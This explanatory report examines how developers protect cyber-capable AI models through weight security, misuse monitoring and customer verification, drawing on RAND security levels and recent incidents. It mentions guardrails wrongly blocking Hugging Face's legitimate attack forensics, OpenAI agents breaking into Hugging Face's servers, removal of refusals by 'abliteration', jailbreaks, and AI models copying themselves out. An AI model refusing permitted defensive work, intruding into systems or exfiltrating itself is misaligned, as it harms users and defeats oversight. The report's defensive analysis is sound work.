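# Model-weight security, private misuse monitoring and customer verification for AI with advanced cyber capabilities

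## Why models with strong cyber skills need protecting

Some AI models can now find unknown flaws in software and use them to break into computer networks with little or no human help. The companies that train these models sell access to them partly because the same skills help people repair software. They also have to keep the models from people who would use them for attacks, so they protect the model files from theft, monitor the service for misuse, and check who their customers are.

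### Weights, hosted models and open models

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Training adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, until the model's output is good. This takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes almost none. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips, or train it further, without asking the developer.

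Most users work with a hosted model. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and answers requests over the internet, so customers receive text but never the weights. The customer's software sends a text, called the prompt, with a key that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the key and may run the prompt through a classifier, a model that labels requests, for example as likely cyber misuse. The machines that hold the weights then calculate the response one fragment of a word at a time, a process called inference. The developer may run a second check before sending the response. When the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, this cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. At each step the developer can refuse the request, keep a record or close the account.

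The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this does not make the model open source, since the developer may keep the source code private. A hosted model has two kinds of safeguards. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they also run classifiers, keep records and can cut off a user's access. Publishing the weights removes the second kind, because people can then run the model without going through the developer's servers. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but users can remove them. Practitioners call one method of doing this "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. That figure is a count of search results and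 is little evidence of how well any of those models works.

Microsoft and NVIDIA say in a joint paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that once others hold the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". A bank that runs an open model can and should add its own filters, but an attacker who runs the same model has no reason to.

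### What strong cyber skills amount to

Breaking into a defended network takes a chain of skills. The intruder finds a vulnerability (a flaw that gives an outsider some control) and writes an exploit (a program that uses it). A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Once inside, the intruder has to gain higher privileges, move between machines and reach whatever is worth stealing. "Advanced cyber capabilities" is a loose phrase that in practice means a model can do much of this chain itself.

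OpenAI has turned the idea into a formal line. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides what safeguards a model needs, has a High level for cyber risk and above it a Critical one. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention;
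- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, the level below Critical, because it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target in testing. A hardened target is a system whose owners have deliberately strengthened it. Roughly, then, a model moves from High to Critical when it can replace a skilled attacker rather than only help one.

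In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 3 September, it had concluded that the model had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, calls Astra the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on the exploitation benchmark ExploitGym and 100% on another, ExploitBench, which therefore can no longer measure improvement.

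Anthropic describes its threshold less precisely than OpenAI does. When announcing Claude Fable 5, it wrote that models of its Mythos class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, equal to or better than Mythos 5 across its internal tests. This comparison ranks the models against their predecessors but doesn't give outsiders a threshold they can check. OpenAI's two conditions at least try to provide one, although words like "many" and "hardened" also leave OpenAI plenty of room for judgement.

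### An outside test

Both companies evaluate their own models, so an independent result counts for more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, that had no deliberately planted way in. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started with a network connection and no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that objective.

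GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of OpenAI's two Astra models, succeeded in every run. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
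| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50.

The test was easier than a typical real attack in several ways. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the runs are better evidence of their ability to move through a network than to break into one. No security team was watching, AISI had switched off some Windows protections, and the network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. However, AISI regards the result as a lower bound, because better tools or a human partner might have improved it.

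AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results are therefore much closer to what a thief could get from Astra than to what an ordinary customer can get, because someone who had the weights could put the model in a similar state.

Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But in the NCSC's experience, British companies often have weak security, and Help Net Security reports that Haigh considered it possible, even "perhaps likely", that the latest models, working alone, would compromise a portion of their networks.

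### Attacks in autumn 2026

Real attacks during the same months used simpler methods. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited AI companies' own analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools to help with their operations. By autumn, government agencies were reporting the same thing from their own casework.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for authorised security testing that let a language model run the steps of an intrusion. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access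 to hosted models. It found that the attacks had changed in speed, persistence and price, but not in the weaknesses they exploited. The frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

ARTEX was the framework that most worried officials. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) summarises an FBI alert of 13 November, which reported its use against finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare, among other sectors. In some incidents the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI widened its warning on 5 December, saying that the campaigns had begun by October and had hit several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI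 cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI wants defenders to contain attacks automatically and require human sign-off on payments.

People still choose the targets and supervise the runs in "largely automated" attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which adds that the FBI gave no count of incidents. The NCSC also gave no figure for its "marked rise". ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites figures from the agency's annual report: 1,831 reported attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's help and 80 were nationally significant.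 But those figures cover attacks of every kind in the year to 31 August, before the autumn rise began.

There is therefore good evidence for the direction of the trend, but not for its size. These statements describe what attackers achieve with freely available software and whatever model they can get cheaply, and don't attribute the attacks to stolen frontier models. The argument for guarding the strongest models rests on the gap between what these attackers achieve and what Astra did in AISI's range.

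### Dual use

Strong cyber skills help defenders as well as attackers, so developers cannot train them out without losing their defensive uses. The clearest example of this dual use is a proof that a flaw is exploitable.

Suppose a reviewer suspects a flaw in a widely used program. Its maintainers have a long queue of suspected flaws, many of them false alarms. A short program that triggers the flaw shows them that the danger is real and how bad it is, and they can run it again later to test their patch. An attacker who gets that program before users have installed the patch has the first piece of an attack. Because the code is the same, the difference between the two uses lies in who runs it, on whose systems and whether they have permission, and a prompt seldom establishes any of these.

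Developers have responded by restricting access to these capabilities. Anthropic's first Mythos model could find zero-days and write working proof-of-concept exploits with minimal human steering. The company limited access to vetted partners because of this dual-use ability, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Android Central reports that OpenAI launched Astra with secure code review available and exploit creation blocked, and that it plans to give trusted users more access later. Until then, ordinary defenders can ask Astra to find flaws but not to write exploits that demonstrate them.

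Refusals of this kind can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. The models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not ban open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite at least as likely.

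### Theft and abuse

People can use a closed model to do harm in two ways. They may steal the weights, either by breaking into the developer's systems or by using the privileged access that some of the developer's staff, software and AI agents have. Or they may abuse the service without stealing the weights.

In most unclear cases, theft of a model can be told from abuse by whether the weights have left the developer's control. A criminal who steals a customer's account key commits abuse, because the key gives only access, which the developer can cancel. A "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals, is also abuse, even if it succeeds completely. An employee who uses an internal version of the model to attack somebody is abusing it too, although checks on outside customers would never catch this.

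Developers protect the weights from theft by limiting who and what can reach them, encrypting stored copies and restricting the ways they could leave the data centre. RAND, a research institute, grades this protection in five security levels, based on how strong an attacker the system can withstand. Developers use misuse monitoring and customer verification to guard against abuse. To protect Astra from both theft and abuse, OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as a possible high risk.

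Monitoring and customer verification work only when requests pass through the developer's servers. If someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the developer cannot see the requests and has no account to suspend. The same is true for anyone the thief gives a copy to. Both measures therefore depend on weight security, which does not depend on them. But weight security does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

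The two failures also differ in how far a developer can repair them, because it can close an abusive account within minutes of noticing it but cannot recall a copied file. ARTEX is a program rather than a model, but it gives an idea of how use of a copied file can continue to spread. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup, 8,427 ARTEX control consoles were visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers.

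## What it means for model weights to be secure

A developer's weights are secure against an attacker if that attacker, after a serious attempt, would probably fail to get a usable copy. The definition has to name an attacker because a measure that stops one may not stop another. For example, encrypting the stored files stops a thief who steals a disk, but not an administrator who holds the key. A list of a developer's security measures, such as locks, encryption and staff training, therefore doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

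The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a scale. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists the ways an attacker might reach the weights, and defines one security level for each class. It covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not sabotage, tampering with training data or misuse of the developer's service.

RAND (2024) focused on weights for two reasons. First, they contain the results of everything expensive that went into a model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Second, weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. The files are terabytes in size, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most people who use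 a model at work never need to read the files.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacity categories, numbered OC1 to OC5. They classify operations rather than groups, so one group's operations can fall into different categories. For example, a capable gang is running an OC2 operation when it scans the internet for easy targets and an OC3 operation when it works for months on a single company.

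| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
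| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets understate the difference between criminals and states. An OC4 operation can also use legal cover and the state's ability to intercept communications, and an OC5 operation can use access that the state has built up over decades. States reuse these assets, so an attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

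OC3 includes insiders. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than a group of ten people with $1 million, but starts with access that outsiders have to work for. RAND put insiders and criminal gangs in one class because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A company that can stop criminal gangs but not its own staff therefore falls short of SL3.

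### The routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen of the 38 are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, and undermining or bypassing the system that controls access. The other 23 are:

- five attacks specific to AI, including copying a model through its outputs, which needs no access to the file;
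- three ways of tapping communications or reaching isolated networks;
- seven kinds of physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover;
- three attacks through suppliers;
- five ways of using people, such as bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

RAND included an attack vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

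Experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
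| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a score is not the chance that somebody steals the weights. An attacker who needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, completes all three about 34% of the time. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protection, roughly SL1, so a well-defended developer should do better than the scores suggest.

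Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of success, because each score describes a single operation. If an attack has a 10% chance of success, which RAND would score as 1, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who notices one may fix the weakness it exploited. Still, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a score of 1 does not mean that they are almost certain to fail.

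### How far to trust the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The experts gave estimates, saw tentative combined scores, suggested changes and discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore RAND's judgment of where opinion centred, not calculated averages. RAND also disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done.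 This mostly corrects scores that are too low, because public records can hardly show that an attack is beyond an intelligence agency's abilities.

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary computer intrusion and less capable attackers, but much less about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low, since most state operations stay hidden for years and government experts said the public never hears of the great majority. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most at SL4 and SL5.

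RAND also gives different counts of the vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state. The main text counts eight, the summary says "about a dozen", and the published scores give nine. The exact number is not important, but the discrepancy is a good reason not to base a decision on a one-point difference between scores.

The scores are also from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering (tricking people) and password cracking. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which the strongest models can now do. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 in AISI's undefended cyber range, well within the OC1 budget. RAND defined its classes by what people can do with a given amount of time and money. Once software carries out much of an attack, one person with $1,000 may run an operation that belongs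 in a higher class, so developers have to judge attackers by their capability rather than their number.

### What the five levels mean

RAND defines SL1 and SL3 systems as ones that can "likely thwart" operations of the matching class. An SL2 system can likely thwart most operations of its class, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most standard operations" by leading state institutions. RAND is even more cautious about SL5, which requires only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. None of the definitions specifies a product or a procedure.

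The framework lists the measures separately, in its benchmarks. Each benchmark describes an example of a system that roughly reaches a given level, with the minimum measures RAND expects at that level. RAND assigned each measure against a particular attack vector to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that vector, meaning a score above 1. It then adjusted the results with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case one fails. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the measures of SL1 and SL2.

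SL1 mostly means using modern commercial products properly. At SL2 the developer applies good practice everywhere and keeps the weights on a limited number of controlled servers. RAND does not count insiders among the attackers at this level and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. SL3 does count insiders. It also assumes that attackers have access or skills the defenders did not expect, so it calls for two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight, along with changes to buildings, hardware and working habits that slow research.

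A developer can implement every measure in a benchmark and still be insecure, for instance if someone leaves a spare copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. It can also reach a security level through measures the benchmark doesn't list. RAND wrote in 2024 that security teams should use the benchmarks to inform their decisions, and that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

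The experts largely agreed about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. Their views on the top levels were incompatible, with some thinking the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker and others holding that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more about which measures belong in a benchmark than about which ones improve security most, so a developer with limited money gets little guidance on where to spend it.

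### A list of controls for SL3

Two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) brought SL3 closer to a standard by setting out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Each control in the NIST catalogue is a general instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. One control requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation decides which commands. Adapting the catalogue to model weights means choosing the relevant controls and specifying how they apply. Many security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, so using it makes SL3 easier to plan, budget for and check.

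The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. Applying the 2024 rule to the 2024 scores puts 29 vectors within reach of OC3 attackers, so the new selection differs from the old one. RAND designed the controls to be implemented gradually within six to 12 months, which is an estimate of what is feasible. A developer might need more time if its security is poor at the start, or less if it has staff to spare. The estimate also covers only SL3, so a developer that finishes on schedule has prepared for attacks by criminals and insiders but not by a state.

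### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working on the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, version 0.1, and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors. Their input helps keep it practical, but the acknowledgement does not commit anyone to endorsing or adopting it.

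The draft is an overlay, meaning that it adds requirements to the NIST catalogue without repeating it. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the web edition of the same draft, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. SL5 has fewer controls than SL3 here only because the draft is incomplete. The draft covers what a developer must plan years ahead, and a real SL5 system would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

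The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Anything they can change within six months can wait, which leaves three things that cannot:

- **Facilities.** The draft takes its rules for buildings from those the US government uses for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with shielding against leaking radio signals, and builders have to design this in from the start.
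- **Hardware.** AI chips need security features that their makers must settle before manufacturing begins. A developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation.
- **Workforce.** Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter protected areas unescorted, and always at least two at a time. Recruiting and checking enough of them takes a long time, and a company cannot lawfully consult everything that a government can.

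Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme with much the same aim. It would prepare hardware, software, staff and facilities so that the country could move to SL5 if that became strategically important.

Thiergart and colleagues use SL5 more broadly than RAND did in 2024. They also want to protect research that would help someone build a similar model, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. They count AI models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, though the draft has no measures specific to these yet. The draft is narrower in that it covers development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection, but not a service for customers. It mainly considers a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would earn more by using its best models internally than by offering them to the public.

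The drafters doubt that private vetting is enough against a state and think governments may have to help. They also do not know whether a developer can secure long-distance links between its sites well enough, even with several layers of encryption. If it can't, staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

### Weights and know-how

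A competitor can also gain from knowing how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, covers this separately. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better training method or a way of running a model more cheaply.

A thief who has a model's weights and suitable chips can use the model immediately, while someone who learns a training method still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to produce one. But the method can improve every model that person trains afterwards, so it may be worth more to a well-equipped rival than any single set of weights.

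Know-how is also much harder to contain. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, as RAND's SL2 benchmark does, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of several terabytes of weights but would not prevent that kind of leak.

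Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore list 44 attack vectors. They kept most of the earlier ones and added six, including former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder and people drawing information out of staff in conversation. Their main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They rate the security of insights on a separate five-level scale, and note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, though, so the security of insights depends partly on the security of weights. A developer that claims to have reached "SL4" should say which asset it means.

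### Certificates and a bribed administrator

Suppose a company has passed every relevant security audit, but one of its administrators, acting alone, can copy the weights, and a criminal group pays that person to do it. Nevo and colleagues score bribery by OC3 attackers at 4, meaning a 60–80% chance of success against a company with ordinary protection. The company is not at SL3, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders and crime syndicates.

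The certificates may all be accurate, but they only confirm that certain controls were in place at the time of the audit. Whether the weights are secure depends on what would happen if someone tried to steal them. A company can pass an audit and still be vulnerable if the standard leaves out an attack, if staff don't follow a rule in practice, or if the system changes afterward. This company is vulnerable because one dishonest person can steal the weights alone. If copying them required two people and the monitoring staff could see the attempt, the same bribe would probably fail, whether or not the company was certified.

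Certification is a small part of RAND's benchmarks. SL3 includes a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information, and SL4 includes the requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, but each is one item in a long list. RAND also points out that foreign agencies can penetrate several kinds of American critical infrastructure, even though those sectors have their own security requirements.

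Standards written for ordinary data centres may be designed for less capable attackers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares existing standards with the threats to data centres that train frontier models. It treats these data centres as a separate class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place that the likely attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders.

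Certification is still useful because it tells outsiders who cannot inspect a developer's systems that somebody else has, and because an audit deadline makes a company do work it might otherwise postpone. Whether certification improves security depends on how a regime enforces its standards. RAND researchers studied this in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors and identified four elements, including leadership, that a regime needs to achieve compliance and promote security.

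### Safe from criminals, or safe only in training

A system that stops criminals but not a foreign intelligence service is secure at SL3 and insecure at SL4. Calling it simply "secure" or "insecure" hides which attackers it can stop. The gap between levels is wide for some attacks. Getting an agent hired, for example, scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so ordinary background checks may be adequate against a gang (OC3) and nearly useless against a state that badly wants the model (OC5).

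Whether SL3 is enough depends on who would want the model and how much harm they could do with it, and RAND leaves that judgement to others. States are obvious candidates to want a model that can find zero-days and break into networks without help. A developer that protects such a model at SL3 should say that it is accepting the risk that a state will take the model.

A model is only as secure as its least protected copy, because an attacker will go for whichever copy is easiest to reach. A developer might train a model in an isolated, heavily guarded building but then serve customers from rented cloud machines, which need the weights to answer requests. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and machines that another organisation runs for itself. A security level reached only in training is little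 evidence that a model already on sale is secure.

A system that runs on rented machines can still be secure. RAND observes that organisations at SL1 gain many protections by using modern cloud providers, whose security is often better than their own. But renting makes the provider's staff, buildings and suppliers part of the system, which exposes the developer to anyone who could bribe or hack them. Confidential computing would let the developer depend less on the provider's honesty, since it is designed to stop the provider from reading what the machines are processing. The draft SL5 standard does not cover serving the model to the public, so a developer could comply fully during training and later have the same weights stolen from a rented server.

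### Whether any system can resist a state

Some security experts think the upper half of the scale cannot be achieved. A determined state has years, a large budget and knowledge of flaws that defenders haven't found, and it needs to succeed only once, while the developer's machines have to use the weights all day. Even organisations that invested heavily in security have suffered severe breaches, and Nevo and colleagues list American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among them. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that no one could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

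The usual reply is that the levels describe likelihood, not certainty. This is a fair reading of the definitions, and it means that one successful theft does not show the whole scale to be useless. A developer that cuts a state's chance of stealing the weights from 90% to 30% has achieved something important, even though it cannot rule out a theft.

But the reply also makes a claim to SL5 very hard to test. The definition allows for some breaches, so a single breach would not refute the claim. Capable states often stay hidden for years, so a long period without a known breach would not confirm it. Developers should hire attackers to look for weaknesses, but those attackers cannot match an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion, so a rating at the top of the scale is mostly an expert judgement about a design.

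Security levels below SL5 are still useful against states. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority (OC5) operations, compared with more than 100 routine (OC4) operations a year each. A developer at SL4 would probably stop most of the routine operations, and a state that still wanted the weights would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to try to steal them.

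RAND has also become more optimistic about SL5 for data centres purpose-built to run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, concludes that builders could make SL5 facilities of this kind today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that key components behave as specified. It also limits connectivity, prevents operators from freely changing the software and tightly restricts physical access. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that detailed design and prototyping should begin now. A service that millions of customers use over the internet, with software that changes every week, could not run under those limits.

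## Limiting access to the weights and the routes out of the data centre

To steal a model, someone has to reach a readable copy of its weights and then move that copy elsewhere. Developers make the first step harder by restricting the privileged access of their staff, software and AI agents. They make the second harder by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, shorter rights

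Ordinary work produces many copies of a model. Training software saves checkpoints, researchers duplicate it for experiments, and each server cluster that handles customer requests needs its own copy. Deleting spare copies and keeping the rest on a few guarded systems removes the easy targets for theft. This is less convenient for researchers, who may find that an old checkpoint they need for a comparison is gone, or may have to run the comparison on machines that another team controls.

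Reducing the number of people with access also lowers the risk of theft. Suppose each account that can read the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. With 1,000 such accounts, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 63%. With 20 accounts, it is 2%. This calculation ignores that attackers choose their targets and would put more effort into each account if there were only 20. But a developer can also protect 20 people much better than 1,000.

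Many companies give engineers administrator rights that never expire, known as standing privileges. Under a time-limited scheme, an engineer requests access to one named system, and that access expires automatically after a few hours. Someone who steals the engineer's login when no access is active cannot use it to reach the weights, although a patient intruder can wait for the next grant. The scheme also slows urgent repairs, so a developer needs an emergency route, which attackers will look for too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists a reduction in standing privileges among the changes the company made to its research systems last summer.

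Hardware-backed login ties an account to a physical object, usually a small key or a chip in the employee's laptop. The object holds a secret that never leaves it and proves its presence at each sign-in, so a stolen password is useless by itself. Apart from lost keys, this barely inconveniences researchers. It does not stop a bribed employee, or an intruder who already controls the laptop while its owner is signed in.

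Two-person approval guards against people like the bribed administrator in the previous section. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues ask for it on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, with at least one of the two people coming from the highest vetting tier. The developer can enforce the rule cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. Two people can still collude, and the NIST catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make that harder. It also warns that waiting for a second approval could be dangerous when a situation needs an immediate response.

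If researchers send forty approval requests a day, the approver will soon stop reading them, and the second signature will add delay without improving security. Developers should therefore require a second signature only for rare and serious operations, such as exporting a checkpoint, and redesign routine work so that it does not need access to the weights.

### Using the weights without reading them

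Most researchers need to run a model but don't need a copy of its weights, so a narrow interface is enough. They send a prompt and get text back, or submit a training job and get a score back, and the weights stay where they are. Someone who steals a researcher's account can misuse the model while the account works, but cannot simply download the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues take this idea furthest with what they call weight enclaves. An enclave is a closed part of an already isolated network, and all work that directly touches the weights happens inside it, including training, inference and research on the model's internal workings. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run there. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

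The draft forbids interactive coding inside an enclave, which would particularly hurt researchers who study a model's internals. They tend to look at a signal, change a line of code and look again, many times an hour. If each changed line needs testing and signing first, they will try far fewer ideas. Some of this research aims to find out whether a model is safe, so a developer should count the delay as a harm to safety as well as to its business.

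An interface can also leak through operations that are harmless individually. A debugging function that returns one internal number reveals almost nothing, but calling it billions of times could expose a large part of the model. Thiergart and colleagues call such cases composition attacks and write that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. They suggest allowing only operations verified not to leak, alone or in combination, though this makes the software harder to build.

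### Logs and vetting

Logging deters and detects insiders more than it stops them. A useful log records every access to the weights and is stored where the people it covers cannot edit it, and somebody has to read it. Logging hardly slows researchers down, but they have to accept that their employer is watching their work.

Vetting is meant to keep out people who are likely to steal. In the SL5 draft, it ranges from baseline checks for the lowest of five tiers to interviews with candidates and their references. Monitoring becomes more intensive with each tier, and some obligations continue after the employee leaves. Because vetting at hiring cannot catch someone who turns against the company later, the draft adds continuous monitoring and lets the insider-threat team suspend access when warning signs appear.

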